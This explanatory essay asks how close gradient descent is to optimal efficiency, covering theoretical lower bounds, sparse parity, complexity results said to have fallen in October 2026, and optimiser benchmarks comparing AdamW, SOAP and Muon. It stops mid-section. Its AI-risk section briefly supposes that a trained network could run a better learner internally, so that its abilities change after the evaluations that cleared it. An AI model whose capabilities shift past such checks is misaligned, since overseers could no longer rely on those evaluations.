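# How Close Gradient Descent Is to the Limits of Efficiency, and What the Remaining Room Means for AI Risk

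## What does it mean for a training method to be efficient?

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains almost every modern AI system. It starts with a neural network whose internal numbers are random, measures the error in the network's outputs, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the method in 1847. Whether another procedure could get the same result from much less data or computing power is an open question, and the answer depends a lot on what one compares.

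### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network uses them to multiply and combine its inputs, layer after layer, to produce an output, such as a label for a photograph. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Large language models have billions of parameters, far too many to set by hand. Training sets them using a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. The loss is usually the average of the errors on each example. A language model's loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

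The gradient records how the loss responds to the parameters. For each parameter it gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed put. Taken together, these rates point in the direction of steepest increase, so the method moves the opposite way. Yarotsky (2026), in *Corner Gradient Descent*, writes the basic step in one line, which in words is:

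new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

A network with a single parameter *w* is enough to show how gradient descent works. The network multiplies its input by *w*, and the training data are two examples: input 1 should give 3, and input 2 should give 6. The loss is the average squared error, and *w* starts at 1. The outputs are then 1 and 2, the errors are −2 and −4, and the loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The gradient is the average of 2 × error × input, or (−4 − 16)/2 = −10. It is negative, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new value of *w* is 1 − 0.1 × (−10) = 2, and the loss falls from 10 to 2.5.

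A step size of 0.2 would have landed exactly on *w* = 3, where the loss is zero. A step size of 0.5 overshoots to *w* = 6, and the loss climbs to 22.5. *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026), a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the general rule. If *L* is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, any step size below 2/*L* is sure to lower the loss, but one far below 2/*L* makes progress slow. Here *L* is 5, so the threshold is 0.4. Real networks have no single constant like this, because the gradient changes much faster in some regions than in others. Their results often depend more on the step size than on any other setting.

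Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data for every step, which is impractical when the data are a large share of the internet. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample, or batch. In the example above, a batch that contains only the first example gives a gradient of −4 and moves *w* to 1.4, while a batch that contains only the second gives −16 and moves it to 2.6. The average of these two values of *w* is 2, the same as the full-data result. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) states more generally that the batch gradient is correct on average and that its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

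### Steps, data and compute

A training method's efficiency can be measured in steps, data or compute, and a method can be efficient in one and inefficient in another. Steps are the number of updates. An update can't start until the previous one finishes, so the number of steps limits how fast a run can finish, however many chips it uses. Data is the number of examples, and compute is the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

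Steps and data trade off against each other through the batch size. When the batch is small, the gradient estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress that each step makes. When the batch is large, the estimate is already close to the true gradient, and further examples add almost nothing. From this picture McCandlish and colleagues derive a simple relation for reaching a given level of performance:

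(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps taken and E the number of examples processed, and S_min and E_min are the fewest possible of each. No batch size reaches both minimums at once. Suppose a task needs at least 1,000 steps and at least 1 million examples. With a batch size of 1,000, it takes 2,000 steps and 2 million examples, twice the minimum of both. A developer who wants to finish sooner could use batches of 10,000, which would take 1,100 steps but 11 million examples. Batches of 100 would take only 1.1 million examples but 11,000 steps.

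A model can process the same text several times, so "data" can mean all the examples processed, which measures work done, or only the distinct ones. Sample efficiency is how much a method learns from a given amount of distinct data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures this by estimating how much data a standard recipe would need to match a new one. If the new recipe gets from 1 billion tokens what the standard one gets from 5 billion, it is five times as data-efficient.

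Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fewer training steps do not always mean less compute. An update rule that halves the number of steps but triples the arithmetic in each one uses 1.5 times as much compute. For a similar reason, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compares methods both by steps and by elapsed time on identical hardware.

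Which kind of efficiency matters most depends on which resource is scarce. If fresh text is plentiful, developers naturally aim for the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. If the text has run out, they can use extra compute to train repeatedly on the text they have or on paraphrases of it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes the limit of that strategy as the lowest loss a model could reach from a fixed body of text with unlimited compute. A training method could make excellent use of compute and still extract only a fraction of what its data contain.

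### The rule, the recipe and the paradigm

The claim that gradient descent is close to optimal is also ambiguous about what "gradient descent" covers.

In the narrowest sense, a training method is the update rule, or optimiser, which is the formula that converts a gradient into a change in the parameters. The one-line step above is the simplest such rule. Common ones, such as AdamW and Muon, modify the gradient before applying it. A fair test of an update rule keeps nearly everything else the same. AlgoPerf, the benchmark run by Kasimbeg and colleagues, fixes the network, dataset, loss, target and hardware. Entrants control the updates, the choice and size of batches, and little else.

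People who talk about progress in AI training usually mean the whole recipe. Gundlach and colleagues count everything except compute as part of the training algorithm, including the network's architecture, the optimiser, the schedule of step sizes, and the balance between model size and data. Data quality is also part of the recipe.

The paradigm is broader still, covering any recipe that uses gradients to train a neural network. Evolutionary search and some forms of statistical inference fall outside it, as does whatever the brain does, if that turns out not to be a form of gradient descent.

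A small change to the earlier example shows how one of these can be at its limit while another is not. Suppose input 1 now gives 5 and input 2 gives 8, so the correct relation is "multiply by 3 and add 2", but the network can still only multiply. Its lowest possible loss is 0.4, at *w* = 4.2. From *w* = 1 the gradient is −16, so a step size of 0.2 reaches 4.2 in one step, and no update rule could take fewer. The update rule is therefore at its limit, but the recipe can still be improved, because adding a second parameter for the constant would allow the loss to fall to zero.

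The same gap could exist one level up, where every gradient-trained network, however good its recipe, might need far more data than some other kind of learner. At each level, it also matters which resource we measure. The developer in a hurry, who used 1,100 steps, was within 10 per cent of the minimum number of steps but used eleven times the minimum amount of data. So a theorem that no update rule can use fewer steps doesn't limit how much cleaner data or a better architecture could save.

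### Compute-equivalent gain and headroom

Researchers need a common unit to compare training methods. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. The paper applies it to improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it also works for training itself.

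Suppose an old method takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train a language model to a target loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 5 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is 10²⁵ divided by 5 × 10²⁴, which is 2. The developer can use half the compute to reach the same loss, or use the full 10²⁵ FLOP and get roughly the model that the old method would have produced with 2 × 10²⁵. The research group Epoch AI calls this larger figure effective compute, which is the gain multiplied by the compute actually used.

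The word "roughly" is needed because a gain can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define it as a function *f*(*C*), such that the new recipe with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old one with compute *C*. If the old recipe's loss, measured above the lowest value any model could reach, falls in proportion to *C*^−0.05, and the new recipe's in proportion to *C*^−0.1, setting the two losses equal gives a gain that grows as the square root of *C*. A gain of 2 at 10²¹ FLOP would then become 20 at 10²³, whereas with equal exponents it would stay at 2. A small experiment can therefore make a scale-dependent improvement look minor.

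For some target losses, the gain is undefined. The network that could only multiply stalls at a loss of 0.4, so no amount of compute would get it to 0.1, and we have no number to divide by the compute the better network needs.

An efficiency gain of 2 does not make a model twice as capable. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish performance, a quantitative metric such as loss on a test set, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly. Efficiency measurements can also omit the compute used to develop a method. OpenAI's analysis of training efficiency counted the final training run but not this development compute, which can be large when developers find an architecture by automated search.

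Headroom is the gain still to come. It is the factor by which training could become more efficient before it reaches a limit:

headroom = compute needed today ÷ least compute that could ever suffice

Suppose, for illustration, that today's best recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some target and the best possible recipe would need 10²². The headroom is then a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A twofold gain in efficiency would reduce it to 500, and about ten doublings would use it up. Anyone with enough chips can measure the compute needed today, but the minimum may depend on a method nobody has found yet. Even so, each improvement that works shows that the earlier headroom was at least as large as the gain, and a proof that no method can reach the target with less than some amount of compute would put an upper limit on the headroom.

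Headroom also depends on what we are allowed to change. Swapping the update rule is one way to change the recipe, so for a given target and given hardware, recipes have at least as much headroom as update rules. Learning by any means has at least as much headroom as recipes. Showing that little is left in the update rule sets only a lower bound on the other two, which may be much larger.

The remaining headroom matters for AI risk because it affects how fast AI could improve without new hardware. If there is a lot, AI systems that do AI research could make training far more efficient on existing chips, and each improvement could help produce the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether that loop could keep accelerating, which would leave people less time to notice and correct a failure. Headroom also determines how few resources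 a dangerous system might eventually need. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which efficiency gains let more actors afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every actor, including the leaders, gets more from the same spending. Chip controls would then restrain both newcomers and leaders less. A trained network might also come to run a more efficient learning procedure inside itself than the one that trained it, so that its abilities keep changing after the tests that cleared it for use. Little headroom would weaken all of these worries, but systems built with today's methods and much more hardware could still be dangerous.

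## What does theory prove about the limits of gradient descent?

For some simple losses, mathematicians have proved the minimum number of steps any gradient-based method needs, so we can calculate exactly how much room gradient descent has to improve. A neural network's loss is much less orderly, so the proofs about it are weaker.

### Convex losses

A loss is convex if it has the shape of a bowl: a straight line between two points on its surface never dips below the surface. A bowl has no false bottoms, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck. Let *L* again be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and let *R* be the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. With a step size of 1/*L*, the loss after *T* steps of gradient descent exceeds its minimum by at most

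*LR*² / 2*T*

The error of plain gradient descent falls as 1/*T*, so ten times the accuracy can take ten times the steps. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a much faster method. Each step first moves a little further in the direction of the previous one, then measures the gradient there and moves downhill. Its error is at most 2*LR*²/(*T* + 1)². To guarantee an error of at most a millionth of *LR*², plain gradient descent needs 500,000 steps and Nesterov's method needs about 1,400, and a step takes almost the same amount of computation in both.

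Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved in *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983) that no method that relies on gradients alone can improve on 1/*T*² for every smooth convex loss. The textbook proof constructs a loss that links the parameters in a chain, so that each parameter after the first has zero gradient until the one before it has moved. If every parameter starts at zero, the first step can move only the first parameter, the second step only the first two, and so on. When the chain has more than 2*T* links, the parameters still at zero keep the error above (3/32)*LR*²/(*T* + 1)², which is about 1/21 of Nesterov's guarantee. Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler roughly halved the guaranteed error in 2016 with a different momentum rule. In 2017 Yoel Drori proved a lower bound that matches their method exactly, so the headroom in steps is 1 for the worst smooth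 convex loss.

Plain gradient descent is especially slow when the bowl is a long, narrow valley. The condition number is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. If it is 10,000, the steep walls force the method to take steps so small that each covers only about a ten-thousandth of the distance left along the valley floor. Plain gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to the condition number, while Nesterov's method takes a number proportional to its square root, which is 100 here. To cut the error by a factor of a million, plain gradient descent is guaranteed to need no more than about 138,000 steps, and Nesterov's method no more than about 1,380. Nemirovski and Yudin's theory gives a matching lower bound here too, so no method that uses only gradients can improve on the square-root scaling.

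These bounds don't apply to methods that use other information. Newton's method also uses the curvature, and it reaches the bottom of a perfectly quadratic valley in one step, but each step takes far more computation. Practical second-order optimisers are designed to get some of that benefit with less computation.

### Losses with many valleys

A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and finding its lowest point can be intractable. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2021) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a single neuron that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. An algorithm that always found those weights quickly could therefore be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

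Theorists usually settle for an easier target, a point where the gradient is almost zero. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ noisy gradients to bring the true gradient's length below a small number ε. Plain SGD already achieves this rate. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as many gradients. The exponent falls to 3 if the gradient from each individual example also changes smoothly, on average, as the parameters move. Some methods exploit this smoothness by reusing earlier gradients to cancel noise.

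The theorem shows that SGD is about as good as possible at finding a point where the gradient is near zero. But developers want a low loss, and training can stall at such a point while the loss is still high.

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) showed that it is hard in general to calculate where gradient descent would end up without taking the steps, even with only two parameters. Each extra digit of accuracy multiplies gradient descent's running time by a constant factor, whereas a real shortcut's running time would grow only modestly with the number of digits. Such a shortcut would also solve every problem in a large class known as PPAD ∩ PLS, for which nobody has a fast method. The result matters less for training than the paper's title suggests, because developers stop large runs well before the parameters settle to even a few digits.

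### Sparse parity

The bounds so far concern minimizing a loss. Learning from data presents another difficulty, because the data may contain a pattern that barely affects the gradient. Theorists study this with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a string of *n* random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in *k* secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find those positions.

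With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Each labelled example eliminates about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples rule out all of them about 98 per cent of the time. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, and fewer than 100 examples are enough to identify the right one. The number of examples needed to identify the rule grows only as *k* log *n*, but that doesn't make the rule easy to find.

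Any two different sets of positions give labels that agree exactly half the time on random inputs, even if the sets share two of their three positions. A learner that has found two of the three secret bits is therefore no more accurate than random guessing.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced a way to turn this into a lower bound. In his statistical query model, a learner submits a function, such as "bit 4 multiplied by the label", and receives only that function's average over all possible examples, with some error. A gradient is a collection of such averages, so a lower bound on queries also limits gradient descent whenever its gradients have similar errors. Because different parities are uncorrelated, a single query can detect only a few of them. With an error of up to 0.1, an unhelpful answer eliminates at most 100 candidates. The learner therefore needs at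 least 196 queries when *n* is 50 and *k* is 3, and more than 10²¹ in the larger puzzle. For a fixed *k*, this minimum grows in proportion to *n*^*k*.

Real networks come fairly close to this. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on puzzles with up to 30 bits and up to four secret positions. For every combination of network, puzzle size and batch size, at least one step size let SGD reach 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 random trials. In most runs, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

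According to Barak and colleagues' analysis, the gradient is slightly different from the start for the weights attached to the secret bits, and many small steps amplify this difference long before it shows up in the loss. Blind search followed by a lucky hit could produce a similar curve, but it should sometimes succeed almost at once, and they saw no such early successes in a million trials.

"Close" is a loose description here, because the number of steps grew as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, and even a small multiplier in an exponent matters a lot. For example, 50³ is 125,000, while 50⁶ is about 16 billion. The exponent also got worse on larger puzzles. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later closed the gap in theory using sign SGD, which keeps only the direction of each parameter's gradient. Sign SGD learns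 from about *n*^(*k*−1) examples, and since each example contains *n* bits, the total work matches the *n*^*k* bound up to smaller factors.

So on this puzzle a gradient method is about as good as any statistical query method, but it can be far worse than a different kind of method. If the labels contain no mistakes, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with one unknown per position. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, finds the secret set from slightly more than *n* examples in about *n*³ operations. For *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, it needs at least as much arithmetic as the query bound, but much less data. For *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, it needs about 10⁹ operations, compared with a query bound of about 10³⁰, a difference of 21 orders of magnitude.

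This method fails if even a few labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict each other. With noise, researchers believe that every method needs a number of steps that grows as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on that belief. The constant in the exponent could still be lowered. In 2012 Gregory Valiant found an algorithm for noisy sparse parity with an exponent of less than 0.8*k*. In the larger puzzle, it would take about six orders of magnitude fewer steps than *n*^*k*, ignoring constant factors. Sparse parity therefore leaves enormous room for improvement when the data are clean and, as far as anyone knows, much less when they are noisy.

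### A network that can imitate any learner

The statistical query bound applies to methods that learn from averages with errors. SGD with a batch size of one instead uses the gradient from a single example, which can preserve every bit of that example, so the bound does not cover it.

Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon used this in *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020). They proved that if some algorithm can solve a learning task in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), SGD can train some network to solve it in polynomial time too, even with a little noise in the gradients. Noiseless parity is one such task. In their construction, the network works like a computer. Some weights act as memory, and the architecture and starting weights are chosen so that each gradient step writes the current example into that memory. Other parts of the network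 carry out the steps of the algorithm, which could be Gaussian elimination.

Full-batch gradient descent can't do the same with comparable noise, because it averages the gradient over all the examples, which makes each one's contribution too small to distinguish from the noise. A follow-up paper, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning Versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), showed that the difference depends on numerical precision. SGD can record individual examples in the weights even with large batches if the gradients are very precise. With coarse gradients and large batches, it can do no more than statistical queries can.

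Abbe and Sandon's proof does not show that ordinary training is close to optimal, because whoever builds its network must already know the efficient algorithm and encode it by hand. Gradient descent only supplies the data to that algorithm. Ordinary networks start from random weights, and the theorem does not imply that training one would discover Gaussian elimination. Developers also use large batches and low-precision arithmetic, which is closer to the conditions in which the statistical query bound applies. The theorem does rule out a general proof that SGD is weak on every possible network, so any limit has to come from the architecture, the starting weights, the batch size or the precision.

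### What fell in October 2026

The lower bounds on gradients and queries don't depend on unproved assumptions about how fast computers can solve problems, because they measure how much information a method must collect. Bounds on computing time usually rely on such assumptions, and two of the most popular ones turned out to be false in October 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong version (SETH) both concern satisfiability. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets them all. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero. SETH holds that as the number of variables allowed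 in each condition grows, the best possible time gets arbitrarily close to 2^*n*.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute both. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time for conditions of any fixed length:

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of *n*, which is enough to refute ETH, but that fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the *O* is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent for a million variables falls from 1,000,000 to about 967,000, and no computer could finish either calculation. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reported OpenAI's caution that practical improvements would take a lot more research. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected no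 immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, in an interview that appeared in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

Brunner and colleagues recover many of the bounds that relied on ETH, with very slightly smaller exponents, by assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This older hypothesis rules out only algorithms whose exponent is at most *n*^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are not that fast. Some results about training also lost support. Besides the NP-hardness proof, Goel, Klivans and colleagues had derived time bounds for fitting a neuron from a stronger relative of ETH, which is now false as well. Brunner and colleagues recover a related approximation bound for 3-SAT, so weaker versions of the training results may follow. The NP-hardness proof depends on P ≠ NP, which remains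 open, and never used ETH.

SETH is harder to replace, and the best-known lower bounds on how much computation attention needs relied on it. Attention is the operation in which a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, compares each token in its input with the others. Comparing *n* tokens takes about *n*² operations, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation, both in training and in use. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) showed that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute attention accurately in substantially less than *n*² time when the numbers involved are large enough.

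The usual argument uses a problem called Orthogonal Vectors, which is to take two lists of *N* bit strings and find a pair, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. A satisfiability problem can be put in this form by splitting its *n* variables into two halves and writing a string for each of the *N* = 2^(*n*/2) settings of each half. If Orthogonal Vectors took only *N*^1.9 time, satisfiability would take about 2^(0.95*n*), which would have contradicted SETH. Much faster algorithms for satisfiability now exist, so that running time no longer contradicts anything.

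But the refutation doesn't provide a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors either, because the implication holds in only one direction. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs nearly *N*² time is still open, so researchers can assume it directly. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, state the quadratic barrier for attention under that assumption. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) is an attempt to rebuild support for the conjecture with a new hypothesis about satisfiability problems whose conditions get longer as the number of variables grows. The guarantee for OpenAI's algorithm doesn't extend to these problems, because it covers only conditions of fixed length.

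Even if the barrier holds, it applies only when the dimension (how many numbers describe each token in a comparison) grows with the length of the text. For fixed dimensions, Huang and Chen give an algorithm that takes nearly linear time in dimensions two and three and about *n*^(4/3) in dimensions four and five, where *n* is the number of tokens. Language models commonly use 64 or more dimensions, and at 64 their formula gives about *n*^1.94, compared with *n*^2 for standard attention. On a text of a million tokens, that would reduce computation by a factof little more than two, and overhead that the formula leaves out could easily outweigh the saving. None of these results limits architectures that replace attention with something that needs less computation.

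Another well-known conjecture was refuted in the same month, which is a reason for caution about the surviving one. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* whole numbers add up to zero, and researchers had long believed that this takes close to *n*² time. Chukhin reports that Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved it in *n*^1.9992 time. For a billion numbers, this exponent would save less than 2 per cent of the time, but it refutes the conjecture. Unconditional proofs would be safer, but few exist. Chukhin proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers need almost *N*² components to solve Orthogonal Vectors, for strings that are long enough. For circuits without that restriction, nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than a constant multiple of *n* components.

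### Worst cases and natural data

Some sceptics use complexity theory to argue that AI can't get far ahead of people. The technologist Ramez Naam reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its creators could design a successor only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that these sceptics misread what the theorems cover. Most hardness results concern exact solutions to the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, yet programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and come within 0.05 per cent of the optimum for 1.9 million. The theorems also leave out constant factors, so two systems with the same bound can differ in speed by orders of magnitude. A system can also obtain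 more hardware. Branwen adds that the bounds may rest on conjectures that turn out to be false, as ETH did.

The reply weakens the argument for a ceiling on AI, but it isn't evidence that gradient descent in particular has much room for improvement. Travelling-salesman programs do well because real maps have a structure that the worst cases lack, and gradient descent may already exploit the structure of natural data in the same way.

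A variant of the parity puzzle shows how structure can make a function easier to learn. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of three bits is their product, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Suppose the label is instead *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The hardest term is the same as before, but SGD can detect *x*₁ from the first term, which makes the second term easy to detect, and the second does the same for the third. *The Merged-Staircase Property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proved that SGD can learn functions of this kind from a number of examples proportional to *n*, while the product alone takes far more. Much of language probably has such a staircase. A model can lower its loss by learning which words are common, then which words go together, then grammar.

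Other tasks, such as a long calculation in which only the final answer counts, are more like pure parity. For these tasks, changing the training data can help more than any update rule. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that tasks such as parity become learnable in polynomial time if the training examples include the intermediate steps. In the puzzle with 1,000 bits and ten secret positions, a learner that gets the running answer after each secret bit has to pick one position out of 1,000 ten times, instead of picking one set of ten positions out of 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets.

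## How much faster could the update rule become?

We can learn little about natural data from worst-case theorems, so only experiments can measure how much a better update rule would save. Researchers usually test new rules on language models against AdamW, which was the standard choice for nearly a decade. In most careful comparisons, AdamW needs 1.1 to 2 times as many tokens as the best alternatives to reach the same loss.

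### AdamW

Plain SGD uses one step size for every parameter, even though the gradient can be steep for some and gentle for others. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. AdamW is a later version that also shrinks every parameter slightly on each step. For a parameter *w* with gradient *g*, it calculates:

*m* = β₁ × old *m* + (1 − β₁) × *g*

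*v* = β₂ × old *v* + (1 − β₂) × *g*²

new *w* = *w* − η × *m* / (√*v* + ε) − η × λ × *w*

*m* is a running average of recent gradients, and *v* is a running average of their squares. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, these averages cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps. The step size η is usually called the learning rate. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ, the weight decay, sets how fast the parameter shrinks.

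Suppose one parameter's gradient is always 100 and another's is always 0.01. For both, *m* divided by √*v* is 1, so both move by η on each step. A third parameter's gradient alternates between +1 and −1. Its *m* stays close to zero while √*v* is 1, so it barely moves. AdamW therefore takes full steps where recent gradients are consistent and very short ones where they cancel out.

### Preconditioning, SOAP and Muon

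Dividing by √*v* is a simple form of preconditioning, which means transforming the gradient before the step so that a long, narrow valley becomes rounder. For example, the loss 5000*x*² + 0.5*y*² has a curvature of 10,000 in *x* and 1 in *y*. Dividing each parameter's gradient by its curvature, as Newton's method does here, reaches the minimum in one step. AdamW instead divides by the gradient's typical size, which is only a rough guide to curvature.

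Rescaling each parameter separately fails when the valley runs diagonally. In the loss 2500(*x* + *y*)² + 0.25(*x* − *y*)², both parameters have the same curvature, so they get the same scaling and the valley stays as narrow as before. To fix this, an optimiser has to use the fact that the loss depends mainly on *x* + *y*.

A full preconditioner has an entry for every pair of parameters. For one weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is about 280 trillion numbers. An optimiser called Shampoo (2018) instead keeps one table of correlations between the rows of the gradient and another between its columns, about 34 million numbers in total. SOAP, a refinement of Shampoo, uses these tables to rotate the gradient into coordinates where the correlations nearly vanish, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, write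 the update as:

*Q*_L × Adam(*Q*_Lᵀ *M* *Q*_R) × *Q*_Rᵀ

*M* is the running average of the gradient matrix, and *Q*_L and *Q*_R are the rotations for its rows and columns.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, does without the tables. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the patterns in *M* but sets all their strengths to roughly 1. Suppose *M* has 3s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere:

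| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 |

This matrix combines a pattern of strength 4, in which all the entries have the same sign, with a pattern of strength 2, in which the diagonal entries have the opposite sign to the others. Muon sets both strengths to 1, which gives an update with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If the gradient stayed the same for many steps, AdamW would move all four entries by the same amount, which would keep only the stronger pattern. SOAP would give the same update as Muon here.

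Finding the patterns exactly is slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. Muon first scales *M* down, then each round turns a strength *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and stays between about 0.7 and 1.1 for the remaining three rounds. Muon trains only the matrices in the network's hidden layers, and AdamW trains the other parameters.

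### The Stanford benchmark

By 2025, papers had claimed that Muon, Sophia, Mars and several other optimisers were twice as fast as AdamW, and that Dion was three times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW. Five of them, like AdamW, scale each parameter separately (Nesterov AdamW, Mars, Cautious, Lion and Adam-mini). Four work on whole matrices (Muon, SOAP, Scion and Kron), and Sophia estimates curvature directly.

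The team trained language models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The smallest amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found best for a fixed amount of compute. The team also trained on two, four and eight times as much data. They tested only a few of the optimisers on the largest model.

They tuned one setting at a time. For the learning rate, for example, they tried every value on a grid and kept a new one if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change lowered the loss by that much. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, then tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale for six more combinations. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs. A full search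 for AdamW at that size reached a loss within 0.003 of the loss from the predicted settings.

They measured speedup by estimating how many tokens AdamW would need to reach another optimiser's final loss, then dividing by the number that optimiser used. This ratio equals the compute-equivalent gain only if both optimisers use the same compute per token.

One of the largest gains came from tuning AdamW better. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore beat the usual baseline by a factor of two without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. Sophia's developers did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate look much lower than it was.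 With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline. The matrix-based ones were the fastest, but their speedup fell from as much as 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on ten standard tests, averaging 67.0 per cent to AdamW's 67.2. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

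### Why the estimates disagree

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, had reported a much larger gain. It found Muon twice as efficient as AdamW on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, almost the same range in which the Stanford team saw the advantage shrink.

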